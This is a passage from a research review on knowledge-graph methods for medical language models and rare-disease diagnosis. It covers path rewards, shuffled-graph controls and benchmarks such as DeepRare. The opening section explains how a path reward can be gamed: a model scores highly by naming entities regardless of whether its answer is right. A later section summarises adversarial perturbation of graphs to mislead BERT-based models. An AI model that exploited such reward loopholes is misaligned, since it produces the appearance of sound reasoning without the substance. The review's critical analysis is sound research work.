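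The path from diabetes mellitus to kidney diseases to anaemia has five such words. Without repetition, the formula gives these scores:

| Path words in the reasoning | Answer | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Right | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| All five | Wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| None | Right | 0 | 0.1 |
| None | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

A wrong answer that mentions every entity on the path earns a higher reward than a right answer that mentions none of them. The formula also ignores how the entities are connected, so "Anaemia causes kidney diseases, which cause diabetes mellitus" gets full marks, and "there is no anaemia" counts as mentioning anaemia. The question usually contains some of the path's entities, so the model can earn part of the reward by repeating them.

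Kansal and Jha describe this as rewarding the model for combining facts correctly, but the formula only rewards it for mentioning the right topics. That can help if a model fails because it never brings up the intermediate condition. But Dedhia and colleagues found that on short paths, their base model often mentioned the relevant facts and still chose the wrong answer.

### Results on longer paths

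Kansal and Jha trained Qwen3 14B, an open model, on 24,660 questions drawn from knowledge-graph paths with one to three links. The version with rewards used 19,660 of these questions for ordinary fine-tuning and 5,000 for reinforcement learning. On ICD-Bench, accuracy was 75.95% with fine-tuning alone and 83.62% with the reward stage. The gain was 7.5 points on four-link questions and 11.1 on five-link questions, although the model had trained on neither length. On the longer paths, it also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both much larger general models.

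They take the growing gain as a sign that the model learned how to combine facts. But ICD-Bench has only 225 five-link questions, so the 11.1-point gain on them is 25 questions. If the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for that gain runs from about 4 to 18 points. The overall figures also imply that the 3,000 questions with two or three links improved by about 7.4 points, almost the same gain as on the four-link questions. The reward stage clearly helped, but its larger gain on longer paths comes from the small set of five-link questions and could be chance.

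Long paths may not require long reasoning either. In one published example, a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, needs help with nutrition during chemotherapy. The path behind the question runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The model mentions neither and still picks the right answer, that anabolic steroids can harm a fetus and she would need contraception. Its response counts as a success at five-step reasoning, although it also wrongly says that she is not yet of childbearing age.

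Dedhia and colleagues limited their training paths to three links because longer ones often pass through weak or meaningless relations. They kept the few sensible longer paths for the test. The trained model scored highest, at 89.3%, on questions built from the longest paths, which had five links.

### How much the path reward adds

The 14-billion-parameter experiment doesn't separate the path reward from the reward for right answers. Kansal and Jha did test them separately on the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model:

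| Training of the 8B model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.9 |
| Plus reward for the answer (0.1 or −1) | 79.5 |
| Plus path reward | 79.3 |
| Plus both | 82.2 |
| Plus path reward and a simpler answer reward (1 or 0) | 68.0 |

Rewarding only the answer gave 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained. The path reward added the other 2.7, about a quarter. An answer-only reward still relies on the graph for its questions, but it would work just as well with questions from a textbook or an exam.

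Even the 2.7 points are uncertain. The path reward and the simpler answer reward each brought the model to about 79% when used alone, but using both left it below the fine-tuned model. This suggests that small changes in training can change the results a lot, and the table gives only one accuracy for each setting. When reinforcement learning was used without fine-tuning first, the path reward did worse than the answer reward at all three training sizes. The paper also doesn't report results for each reward alone by path length, so it isn't known whether the path reward is responsible for the gain on five-link questions.

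### The same graph on both sides

The training questions, rewards and test questions all come from one graph, and the same method produced both sets of questions. Kansal and Jha checked for one form of leakage by counting how many consecutive links each test question shares with a training question. Most share at least one. Accuracy on those that share none was 82.0%, close to the overall score, so memorising individual links probably explains little of the result. Only about 37 questions share a chain of three links, too few to tell whether memorising chains affected accuracy.

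This check can't detect other similarities between the two sets. A model trained on 24,660 of these questions can learn how the wrong options are built, which relations are most common in the graph and which answer is marked correct when several are medically valid. General models haven't been trained on these patterns, which could explain part of their lower scores. Shuffling the wrong options lowered the trained model's score by only 1.2 points, so it doesn't rely on their order, but it could still recognise their style. A set of questions or patients from another source would test this, though Kansal and Jha scored their model only on ICD-Bench.

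The results by path length also don't measure performance on rare diseases. A five-link path can consist entirely of common conditions and treatments, such as pregnancy and chemotherapy, while a single link can describe a disease with 20 known patients. The training may still help with rare diseases, because the method of choosing starting points brings little-used entities into the training questions. The researchers could test this by grouping the existing test questions by how common each disease is, or by removing every path that passes through certain diseases from the training questions and rewards.

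### Tests on patient notes

Khatwani, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Brittleness and Promise*, tried a related idea and tested it outside the graph. They trained language models to judge whether a path through UMLS leads from a patient's findings to the right diagnosis. They reasoned that checking a path should be easier than finding one.

Researchers extracted the medical concepts from 326 daily intensive care progress notes and followed every path of up to two links from those concepts in a knowledge graph. They counted a path as correct if it ended at one of the patient's diagnoses. This gave 27,535 training examples. In one task the model chose the correct path from ten, and in another it filled in a missing step. The researchers compared five such tasks and eight training methods on three small open models.

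Some of the training methods produced models that judged paths well, but the skill transferred only weakly to summarising a patient's diagnoses and answering medical exam questions. This may be because the methods counted any path that ends at the right diagnosis as correct, even if its links have nothing to do with why the patient is ill. A model can therefore learn to recognise a plausible diagnosis at the end of a path and ignore the steps. The tests were also fairly small, with 237 notes and 251 exam questions, and the main score for the summaries measured word overlap, which can fail to credit a correct diagnosis that is worded differently.

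Kansal and Jha attribute this weak transfer to training that didn't build up from simple paths to complex ones, and say their approach overcomes the problem. But they didn't test their method on tasks outside the graph, where Khatwani and colleagues found the weakness.

*Lung-R1*, a study of lung disease, separates the two kinds of skill more clearly. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a graph with 164,308 links and trained Qwen2.5 models on 11,578 questions generated from it and 3,569 patient records. For each record, a language model used the graph to write out the reasoning from the patient's findings to the diagnosis. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores, on a scale of 0 to 5, for 250 questions about lung medicine and 300 real patient records.

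| Training material | Knowledge questions | Diagnosis from records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 3.70 |
| Graph questions | 4.08 | 3.49 |
| Patient records | 3.66 | 4.26 |
| Both | 4.11 | 4.35 |

Training on knowledge-graph questions alone improved the model's medical knowledge but made its diagnoses worse. Training on patient records improved its diagnoses and left its medical knowledge unchanged. Adding the graph questions to the patient records improved diagnosis slightly more than the records alone. Graph questions therefore seem to be a useful supplement to real cases but a poor substitute for them, so they will probably help less with diseases that have no cases to train on.

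Training on reasoning written with the graph's help raised the diagnosis score by 0.16 for this model and by 0.05 for a 14-billion-parameter one. No version was trained on reasoning written without the graph, so the gain may come from worked-out reasoning in general rather than from the graph.

Zeng and colleagues also used a more careful reward than Kansal and Jha's. It checks whether the graph supports each medical claim and whether the model follows the links in the right direction, and it adds a score for the diagnosis. Training with this reward raised the larger model's knowledge score from 4.30 to 4.42, but its diagnosis score only from 4.3575 to 4.3583, a total gain of about a quarter of a point across all 300 patients. The stricter reward did not make the graph more useful for diagnosis here, but the model had already reached a high score from fine-tuning. The records also follow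 the hospital's usual mix of diseases, so the average could hide a gain on rare lung diseases.

### Repairing missing facts first

Rewarding a model for combining links may do little if it doesn't know the individual links. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) tested this with two graphs of about 6,000 facts each, one on diabetes and one on gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on one question about each fact, then asked a second question about each to find which facts the model still didn't know.

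On gastroparesis, the model got 165 of 6,018 questions wrong. A language model acting as judge found that 10 of these errors came from false or unsupported facts and 92 from facts the model hadn't learned. The other 63 questions were faulty. For each missing fact, the researchers generated several new questions, up to seven for the facts that were hardest to learn, and trained the model again.

After ten rounds, the model answered every remaining question correctly. The researchers had removed 75 facts by then, including 30 that the judge considered true but the model could not learn. The perfect score therefore leaves out some of the hardest facts, which matter most in a study of what models fail to learn.

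The team then applied reinforcement learning on questions with one or two links and tested on questions with three to five. They changed the path reward so that it applies only if the answer is right, which means a wrong answer that mentions the whole path scores −1 instead of 0.5. The reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.21 points without repair and by 1.31 to 3.26 points after repair.

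These gains are smaller than Kansal and Jha's 7.7 points partly because the models had fewer errors left, so the share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. The reward stage removed about 32% of the remaining errors in Kansal and Jha's experiment. In this one, it removed at most 14% without repair, and 44% after repair on the three-link gastroparesis questions. So a reward stage can help very little when a model has gaps in its basic facts.

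It is less clear that repair works because it fills those gaps. Repair also adds up to ten rounds of training, and none of the nine versions that Fonseka and Jha compare got the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen facts. Their other change, showing the model related facts from the same passage when generating training questions, raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points before any repair or reward. For these models, adding context to the training questions helped more than the reward stage did without repair.

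Repair could suit rare diseases well because it finds what a model doesn't know and teaches only that. It resembles oversampling, but with new wording each time. The experiment doesn't test this use, because it covered diabetes, one of the most common diseases in the world, the training included every basic fact the model needed, and the test questions again came from the same graphs. A direct test would repair a model's knowledge of some rare diseases, leave others alone, and compare how well it diagnoses real patients with each group of diseases.

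## Control experiments with shuffled, random and incomplete graphs

When a knowledge graph raises a model's score, the facts in the graph are only one possible cause. The component that processes the graph adds weights, which might help regardless of what the graph contains. It often adds text too, such as the names and synonyms of diseases. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, a problem that Edin and colleagues found in medical coding. A control experiment keeps the added weights, text and tuning the same and changes only the graph.

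### What each control separates

| Control | What the researchers change | What a lower score means |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | They remove the graph and the component that reads it | The whole package helps, for whatever reason |
| Shuffled links | They reconnect the links at random | The model uses which entities the links connect |
| Random links | They replace chosen links with an equal number of random ones | The choice of links matters, not just their number |
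| Removed facts | They delete the fact that answers the question | The model needed that fact and couldn't infer it from others |
| Plain text | They give the model the same facts as sentences | The graph format itself helps |

A good shuffle keeps the number of links for each entity, as Brière and colleagues' shuffle did, because a model can score fairly well just by favouring diseases with many links. If a shuffle changed these numbers, the score could drop because that cue was gone rather than because the facts were scrambled. Swapping the ends of two links keeps the numbers the same. For example, "disease A causes seizures" and "disease B causes anaemia" become "disease A causes anaemia" and "disease B causes seizures".

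*The Mechanism Matters* (2026) tested this kind of shuffling on agents that learn to act in small grid worlds, and the graph's benefit collapsed. The study also tested missing facts separately from wrong ones by identifying the few relations the agents use, then either deleting them or pointing them at the wrong entity.

If researchers shuffle the graph after training, the model has already learned to use it, so the drop in its score shows how much it relies on the graph. If they shuffle before training, the model can learn to ignore the useless links, so the drop is a better measure of what it gains from the real ones.

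### Two early warnings

Two older studies suggested that models might benefit little from a graph's facts. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained question-answering models and recommender systems with a graph, then froze the models and altered every link in the graph. They evaluated question answering with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts, on two multiple-choice tests. The table gives the percentage accuracy of MHGRN, which combines BERT with a graph network.

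| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (BERT alone) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Every link moved to a wrong entity | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Graph network's output replaced by zeros | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On CommonsenseQA, altering the links removed the whole gain. The questions in that test come from ConceptNet, so the graph holds facts close to the answers. On OpenBookQA, the model kept nearly all of its 6-point gain with ten links left. It kept 4.4 points even when the graph network passed on only zeros, so most of the gain can't have come from reading facts at test time. Training alongside the graph network may have improved the text part of the model, or the baseline may have had worse settings.

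The recommender systems gave mixed results. On music data, one scored 56.0 with the real graph, 55.9 with random neighbours and 50.8 with no graph, where 50 is chance. Having a graph helped, but the real one was barely better than random neighbours. Another, RippleNet, fell from 56.2 with the real graph to 51.0 with random neighbours.

Raman and colleagues also trained a program to change the graph's relations without hurting accuracy, and the changed graph kept about half of the gain on CommonsenseQA. This is weaker evidence than random scrambling, because the program was rewarded for steering the model towards the right answers.

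Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN Is a Counter?*, pruned graph networks on the same two tests to see which parts could be removed without reducing accuracy. They could remove the vectors that describe individual concepts, but not the link types. They then built a model that passes a single number along each link and adds up the results. It has about 3,000 trainable weights, compared with 547,000 to 2.8 million in the networks it replaced, and it outperformed them on both tests. Even a plain count of each kind of link did about as well as the complex networks.

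The complex networks therefore probably weren't reasoning along chains of facts, or at least doing so didn't improve their results on these tests. The links still matter, though, because the count depends on which ones exist. Counting could be a problem for rare diseases, because a disease with five recorded findings will usually have fewer links to a patient's symptoms than one with fifty, whichever is the right diagnosis.

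### Shuffled and random links since then

In most of the more recent controls, the links mattered. Passigan, Zhu and Ning (2025), in *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, predicted how a drug changes the activity of 978 genes in a cell, using a graph that connects drugs with proteins, diseases and biological processes. No test drug shared its chemical core, or scaffold, with a training drug, so the test resembles one on unseen case types. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured activity for the 50 most strongly affected genes.

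| Network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No graph | 0.683 |
| No graph, plus an average of the drug's target proteins | 0.681 |
| Real graph | 0.708 |
| Graph with shuffled links | 0.537 |
| Graph with random descriptions of its entities | 0.572 |

Shuffling the links lowered the score by 0.171, so the network clearly relied on them. But the real graph improved the score by only 0.025 over the network without a graph. The network scored lower with shuffled links than with no graph at all, so a comparison with the shuffled graph alone would have overstated the real graph's benefit about sevenfold.

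On a random split, where test drugs often shared a scaffold with training drugs, the networks with and without the graph all scored about 0.69. The graph helped only with unfamiliar molecules, as the theory of structured priors predicts. That advantage is a little uncertain, because the team kept whichever version of each network scored best on the test set.

Liang, Ma and Zhu (2026) ran the equivalent control on criminal charges in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction*. They collect keywords from case reports and have a language model keep those that correspond to legal elements. An algorithm then looks for causal links among these factors and the charges. The data alone often isn't enough to determine whether a link exists or which way it runs, so they ask a language model to decide, with statutes and cases in the prompt. During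 training, they use the finished graph to direct the attention of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, towards words with a strong causal effect on the charge.

For the control, they kept the same factors but added an equal number of uncertain links at random. They ran both versions on five groups of easily confused charges from CAIL2018:

- personal injury
- violent acquisition of property
- fraud and extortion
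- embezzlement and misappropriation of public funds
- abuse of power and dereliction of duty

The language model's links gave higher accuracy in every group at every training size, including 5% and 1% of the data. With half the data, accuracy with these links ranged from 84.9% for violent acquisition to 93.8% for fraud and extortion.

This is good evidence that the choice of links matters, but the paper shows the control's scores only in a chart, so the size of the lead is hard to judge. The experiment also lacks a version that leaves the uncertain links out. Part of the lead may therefore come from the random links misleading the model, as the shuffled ones did in the drug study. The full method beat a standard BERT variant by only half a point on these charges (89.3% against 88.8%). The charges aren't especially rare either. The collection has 30,183 cases, so 1% would be about 300, or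 about 60 per group.

The effect of putting a knowledge graph in a language model's prompt depends on the model. Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026), in *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, asked three models to propose solutions to 100 battery research problems, with 15 to 18 graph facts for each. They scored how much of the supplied graph appeared in the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.29 higher with a real graph than with a random one, compared with 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.01 for Mistral 7B. These scores measure whether an answer mentions the graph's terms, not whether the solution would work. Random subsets of the real facts also recovered much of the full graph's effect, so the exact selection often mattered little.

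### When the needed fact is missing or wrong

Entries for rare diseases often have gaps, so it matters what a system does when the fact it needs is missing. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used software to find rules in a graph, such as that two children of the same parent are siblings. They then deleted facts that a rule could recover, but kept the facts that the rule needs. For example, if the link between Justin Bieber and his brother is deleted, a system can still find the brother through their father. They also replaced names with random numbers so that a language model couldn't answer from memory.

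One study tested six systems that retrieve graph facts for a language model, and most did noticeably worse when the graphs were incomplete. Systems trained on such questions declined less than those that relied on prompting. In about 70% of the failures, the system never found a path to the answer, and in the other 30% it found one but still answered wrongly. The questions were answerable, since GPT-4o got 90–94% right when its prompt included the path and the rule. The six systems used Llama 2 7B or GPT-3.5, which are far behind current models, and a stronger model might search better.

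For a seventh system, the average score hid the damage from the incomplete graph. On a graph of family relations, the system found at least one right answer for 60% of the questions with the complete graph and 58% with the incomplete one. But the share of these successes that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%.

Wrong facts can also make a graph harmful, as the worked example with one wrong frequency suggested. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) asked models the same questions with four versions of a graph: intact, with a needed link missing, with wrong links in place of the needed ones, and with right and wrong links together. When wrong links replaced the needed ones, every existing method that read the graph scored between −36 and −74, where a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. Methods that ignored the graph avoided this harm but did not benefit from the graph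 when it was intact. A wrong entry may be especially harmful for a rare disease, because the model has less knowledge of its own to check the entry against.

### Vectors in place of names

Some systems pass the graph to a language model as vectors instead of text, a technique called structural prompting. An encoder computes a vector for each entity from its links, and a small adapter converts the vector into input for the language model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Have We Designed Generalizable Structural Knowledge Promptings?*, tested 16 combinations of encoder and adapter with Llama 3 8B. They left the important names out of the prompts, so the model had to rely mainly on the vectors.

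When asked to name an entity that was new to the adapter, the model never produced the exact name with any of the 16 combinations. In a related task, it had to describe a person from the vectors of linked entities. The correct person was Franz Grashof, a German university teacher of mechanics, but one of the best responses described a German engineer called Friedrich Ernst Petersen. The vectors had conveyed the kind of person but not his identity. A diagnosis system with this weakness might name the wrong disease from the right family.

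Scores were much higher on multiple-choice questions, where the model completed a fact from four options and was right 67–94% of the time, depending on the combination. Zhang and colleagues also left 20–60% of the entities out of training, and facts with unseen entities scored nearly as well as the others. But a model can often rule out a wrong option by its type, such as a city in a list of professions. When the model had to judge whether a single fact was true, 14 of the 16 combinations scored below 56%, against 50% for guessing. The unseen entities were probably new only to the adapter, since the encoders learn their vectors from the graph. The closest medical parallel is a disease with no labelled patients but a good graph entry.

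Zhang and colleagues held out entities but not relation types. *UniRel* (2025) tested models on graphs with unseen entities and relations, and the models still picked out valid parts of the graph. As the researchers replaced more names with random identifiers, Qwen models got steadily worse, while Llama models were less affected. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that restoring the names raised scores. Some of the models' apparent skill at using a graph may therefore come from knowledge they already associate with the names.

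### The same facts as plain text

If the facts in a graph help, the same facts written as sentences might help just as much, but few studies compare the two on identical content. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, wrote source texts containing 40 invented medical facts that no model could have learned. Without the texts, the language model answered 20% of 80 questions correctly, about chance. With the relevant text in the prompt, it answered all of them correctly. A system that extracted the facts into a graph and looked them up also answered all 80 correctly.

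The graph halved the number of calls to the language model, because the system extracted each fact once and reused it. The test was too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy, and it put the right text in the prompt, whereas a real system would have to find it. Both researchers work for the company behind the graph software, but the accuracy result doesn't favour their product.

The larger experiment used PrimeKG, a public medical graph, and exam questions from MedQA. Across four models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, adding the graph changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +1.4 points, within the margin of error. On questions about invented drugs and diseases, the same method raised accuracy from about 22% to nearly 100%. PrimeKG probably didn't help because the models had already learned its facts.

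Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tested the models on 13 drugs approved in 2026. Without the graph, the models matched about 84% of them to the right condition, mostly because drug names follow conventions that reveal the type of drug. They usually matched the new drug for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, but matched the one for blastic plasmacytoid dendritic cell neoplasm, a rare blood cancer, only once in 12 attempts. The second drug's name gives no hint of the disease, and a graph lookup found the answer. In this small sample, whether the graph helped depended less on how rare the disease was than on whether the model could work out the answer without it.

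The measured gain also depends on whether the baseline may use its own knowledge. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) found a large benefit from Wikidata facts, which were almost certainly in the model's pretraining data. Its prompt forbade the baseline to use its own knowledge, whereas Mandarapu and Kunkunuru allowed theirs to. A fair test of whether a graph helps lets the model without the graph use everything it learned in training.

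### Controls on rare types

A graph's content matters most when the answer depends on particular links, the model can't supply those links itself, and the system can find them in the graph. Rare types should often meet the first two conditions, but researchers seldom run these controls on rare types alone. Guo and colleagues did, and their system ranked rare diseases hardly better than chance when the graph was shuffled. Hu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues reported scores for their rarest types but didn't test a shuffled graph.

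The small number of cases may be one reason. Suppose that a model with the real graph and the same model with a shuffled one differ on 20% of cases, with one right and the other wrong. If their scores are close, the 95% interval for the difference on $n$ cases is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}}$$

With 49 cases, about as many as Hu and colleagues had for their rarest charges, the margin of error is 12.5 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points takes about 300 cases. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's pilot with eight questions, the graph seemed to help weak models by 25 points and hurt strong ones by 12.5, but the pattern disappeared with 200 questions.

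Researchers could pool the cases of many rare types and shuffle only those types' links in the graph. This would show whether a gain on rare types comes from their own entries or from the entries for related, better-known types.

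## Benchmark studies of rare-disease diagnosis

Researchers can also test whether structured knowledge helps by giving several systems the same patient cases and counting how often each one identifies the right disease. In most rare-disease studies, a curator or a program has already turned each patient's history into a list of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms. These studies compare ranking tools built on the ontology with language models, both with and without access to curated sources.

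### Exomiser against language models

Most of these studies use the ranking tool Exomiser for comparison. Genetics laboratories normally run it on a patient's DNA data and HPO terms together. It sets aside gene variants that are common in the population or look harmless, then ranks the remaining genes by how closely the patient's findings match what curators have recorded for each gene in people and animals. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* reports a test on 134 patients with rare retinal diseases. Exomiser ranked the right variants first for 74% of them, but for only 3% when it ran without the HPO terms. The gain from matching symptoms is very large, but the run without HPO terms had no information about the patient's illness.

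Exomiser can also rank diseases from HPO terms alone. Researchers use this mode to compare it with language models, as in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), which introduced the model RaDaR.

*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025; final journal version February 2026) tested language models on 5,213 published cases of 378 genetic diseases. Software put each patient's sex, ages and findings (16 HPO terms on average) into a template, and each model returned a ranked list of diseases. The team matched each name to the disease hierarchy Mondo and accepted the broader disease as well as the exact genetic subtype. For example, "geleophysic dysplasia" counted as right for geleophysic dysplasia 2. A fixed rule is useful because human judges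 often disagree. In an earlier study with 80 teaching cases, two scorers gave the same score only 66% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of cases with the right disease at or above each rank.

| System | First | Top 3 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, HPO terms only | 35.5 | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| o1-preview, the best language model | 23.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical model | 19 | 28 | 31 |

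With so many cases, chance can't explain Exomiser's 12-point lead over o1-preview. But several of the researchers also develop Exomiser, the models received only a list of terms instead of a doctor's account, and o1-preview dates from September 2024.

Results for newer models are mixed and depend on the cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) assembled *RareBench*, a widely used collection, from public sources and a Beijing hospital. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 1,197 RareBench cases. GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 35.3% of them, against 23.2% for Exomiser. But on GraphRareBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, scored below both Exomiser and LIRICAL. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so results for current models could be different on both collections.

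Scoring rules also affect results. Yang and colleagues ran Exomiser on 5,213 cases from the repository that Reese and colleagues used. It ranked the right disease first in 27.0% of cases, compared with 35.5% in Reese and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues' main score required the exact Orphanet code, which probably explains much of the drop. This 8.5-point difference is more than two thirds of Exomiser's lead over o1-preview.

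RareBench also includes an early attempt to help language models with a graph. It links 9,260 diseases to 17,232 findings and weights each finding by its information content, which is higher for findings that occur in fewer diseases:

$$IC(t) = -\log(\text{share of diseases that have finding } t)$$

A finding scores 6.8 if it is recorded for 10 of the 9,260 diseases and 2.2 if it is recorded for 1,000. Random walks along the graph, weighted by these scores, select similar solved cases as examples for the prompt. The examples did not help GPT-4, but they helped the other models, in some cases enough to outperform it. This result fits the prediction that stronger models gain less from added knowledge. It is weak evidence on whether the graph's facts help, because the prompts contained solved cases and the graph was used only to choose them.

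### How DeepRare uses its tools

DeepRare, published in *Nature* in February 2026, gives a central language model, normally DeepSeek-V3, access to more than 40 tools and knowledge sources. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*.

If the patient's history is free text, a language model first extracts the findings, and an encoder matches each one to the nearest HPO term or drops it if no term is close. The system then searches the web, PubMed, Orphanet, HPO and OMIM, along with a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. PhenoBrain ranks possible diseases by combining several statistical methods, and PubCaseFinder ranks them by matching the patient to published case reports. If there is DNA data, Exomiser ranks the genes.

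DeepSeek-V3 uses all this to draft a list of diagnoses. The system looks up each one in turn, and the model assesses whether it fits the patient. If the model rejects them all, the system starts again with a wider search.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each system ranked the right disease first (recall@1) from HPO terms alone. It covers five of the seven public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the cases | Cases | PhenoBrain | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepRare |
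|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDD | Gene–disease database | 2,283 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 43.0 |
| LIRICAL | Published articles | 370 | 27.1 | 33.2 | 56.0 |
| RAMEDIS | Uploads by researchers | 624 | 20.7 | 40.1 | 72.6 |
| HMS | German outpatient clinic | 88 | 22.4 | 42.1 | 57.0 |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | American hospital notes | 1,875 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 29.2 |

Averaged over all seven datasets, DeepRare scored 57.18%, and the next best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, scored 33.39%. This average gives a dataset of 40 cases the same weight as one of 2,283. If every case counts equally, DeepRare scores about 43.7% and Claude about 28.3%, so DeepRare still leads, by about 15 points instead of 24.

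Adding more agents alone doesn't produce such a gain. MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss the case, scored 18.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while the model by itself scored 27.1%. A simpler system that added retrieval to DeepSeek-V3 scored 31.3%.

The gene data come from two Chinese hospitals. On 168 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare's recall@1 was 69.1%, against 55.9% for Exomiser. On 162 cases from a children's hospital in Hunan, it was 63.6%, against 58.0%. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so these differences measure what the rest of the system adds. DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first for about 22 more patients in Shanghai and nine more in Hunan. If the two systems disagreed on a fifth of the cases, the margin of error would be about 7 points, and the Hunan difference could be due to chance.

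Without the gene data, DeepRare scored 39.9% and 33.3% on the same two sets. The gene data, which reach the model through Exomiser's ranking, therefore added about 30 points, more than twice what the rest of the system added to Exomiser. *RareCollab* (2026), another language-model system for genetic diagnosis, also beat Exomiser, including in a test that restricted which databases the systems could use, where it ranked the right answer first in 39% of cases.

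Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience with rare diseases. On 163 Xinhua cases, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4%, compared with an average of 54.6% for the physicians, a difference of about 16 patients. The physicians could use search engines and reference works but not AI. Both DeepRare and the physicians saw only the HPO terms, not the patient or the original notes. Xinhua cases have four terms on average, so both had little information to work from. DeepRare's case bank also includes 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. Doctors who know that hospital's patients have a similar advantage, but they can't recall past cases as thoroughly.

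DeepRare's recall@1 was above 80% for 31.8% of diseases with ten or fewer test cases, compared with 26.6% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most of these diseases probably have a single case, since the DDD set alone has 2,283 cases of 2,150 diseases. The number of test cases also reflects how often a disease appears in the collections, which is only loosely related to how rare it is.

### What the ablations credit

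Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare with parts switched off. One version kept only the search for similar cases, and another kept the other tools and the step where the model checks its own diagnoses. The last column covers 153 Xinhua patients whose diseases don't appear in the case bank. It uses DeepSeek-V3, and the other columns use GPT-4o.

| Version | HMS | LIRICAL | MME | RAMEDIS | Diseases not in the bank |
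|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.7 | 31.1 | 2.5 | 35.5 | 26.1 |
| With case search | 47.7 | 41.4 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 30.7 |
| With tools and self-checking | 50.0 | 39.5 | 42.5 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| Full system | 54.5 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 73.2 | 37.3 |

Most of DeepRare's gain on RAMEDIS came from searching for similar cases, which added 34.6 points, while the tools with self-checking added 1.4. RAMEDIS has 624 cases but only 74 diseases, so the case bank often holds other patients with the same disease. The search compares lists of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms, so the ontology supplies the vocabulary, but the model receives solved cases, which are much like labelled training examples.

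The column for diseases missing from the bank is the closest to a test on unseen types. DeepSeek-V3 alone correctly diagnosed 40 of the 153 patients. Either addition raised that to 47, and both together raised it to 57. Case search helped even with these diseases, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because it finds diseases with similar symptoms.

None of these versions tests curated catalogues such as Orphanet, OMIM and HPO separately from the other tools. The ablation groups them with web search, PubMed, two ranking programs and self-checking, so the structured sources could account for most of the seven extra patients or for none of them.

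*RareAgents* (2024), an earlier system of cooperating agents, shows a similar pattern. With Llama 3.1 8B, its recall@1 was about 45.1%. Removing the memory that supplies context for a new case lowered this by 5.6 points, and removing the medical tools lowered it by 1.5.

The reasons for DeepRare's failures also bear on what knowledge could add. Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from its top five:

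- In 82 cases, the model weighed the findings badly. It might, for example, give too much importance to a common antibody and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase.
- In 77, it chose a disease that looks the same from symptoms alone.
- In 31, it chose a related disease with a similar underlying cause.
- Ten cases involved a false fact or a misuse of retrieved evidence.

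A table of how often each finding occurs in each disease, such as the one LIRICAL uses, is a natural way to correct errors in weighing findings. It can do little to distinguish diseases that look alike, because that requires genetic data.

### A specialised model with a graph

Yang and colleagues built RareSeek-R1 by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter open model on 149,341 medical texts, about a third of them hospital records, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. When making a diagnosis, the model can also retrieve links between variants, genes, findings and diseases from a graph that combines HPO, OMIM, Orphanet and two databases of gene variants and their effects, ClinVar and HGMD.

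The team ran the finished model with and without this retrieval, so the graph's contribution is easier to see than in DeepRare. The table shows recall@1 in percent.

| Cases | Input | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,213 published cases | Findings | 21.0 | 41.4 |
| | Gene variants | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| | Both | 55.0 | 73.4 |
| 147 hospital patients | Full notes | 31.2 | 33.2 |
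| | Gene variants | 47.7 | 55.7 |
| | Both | 57.5 | 77.0 |

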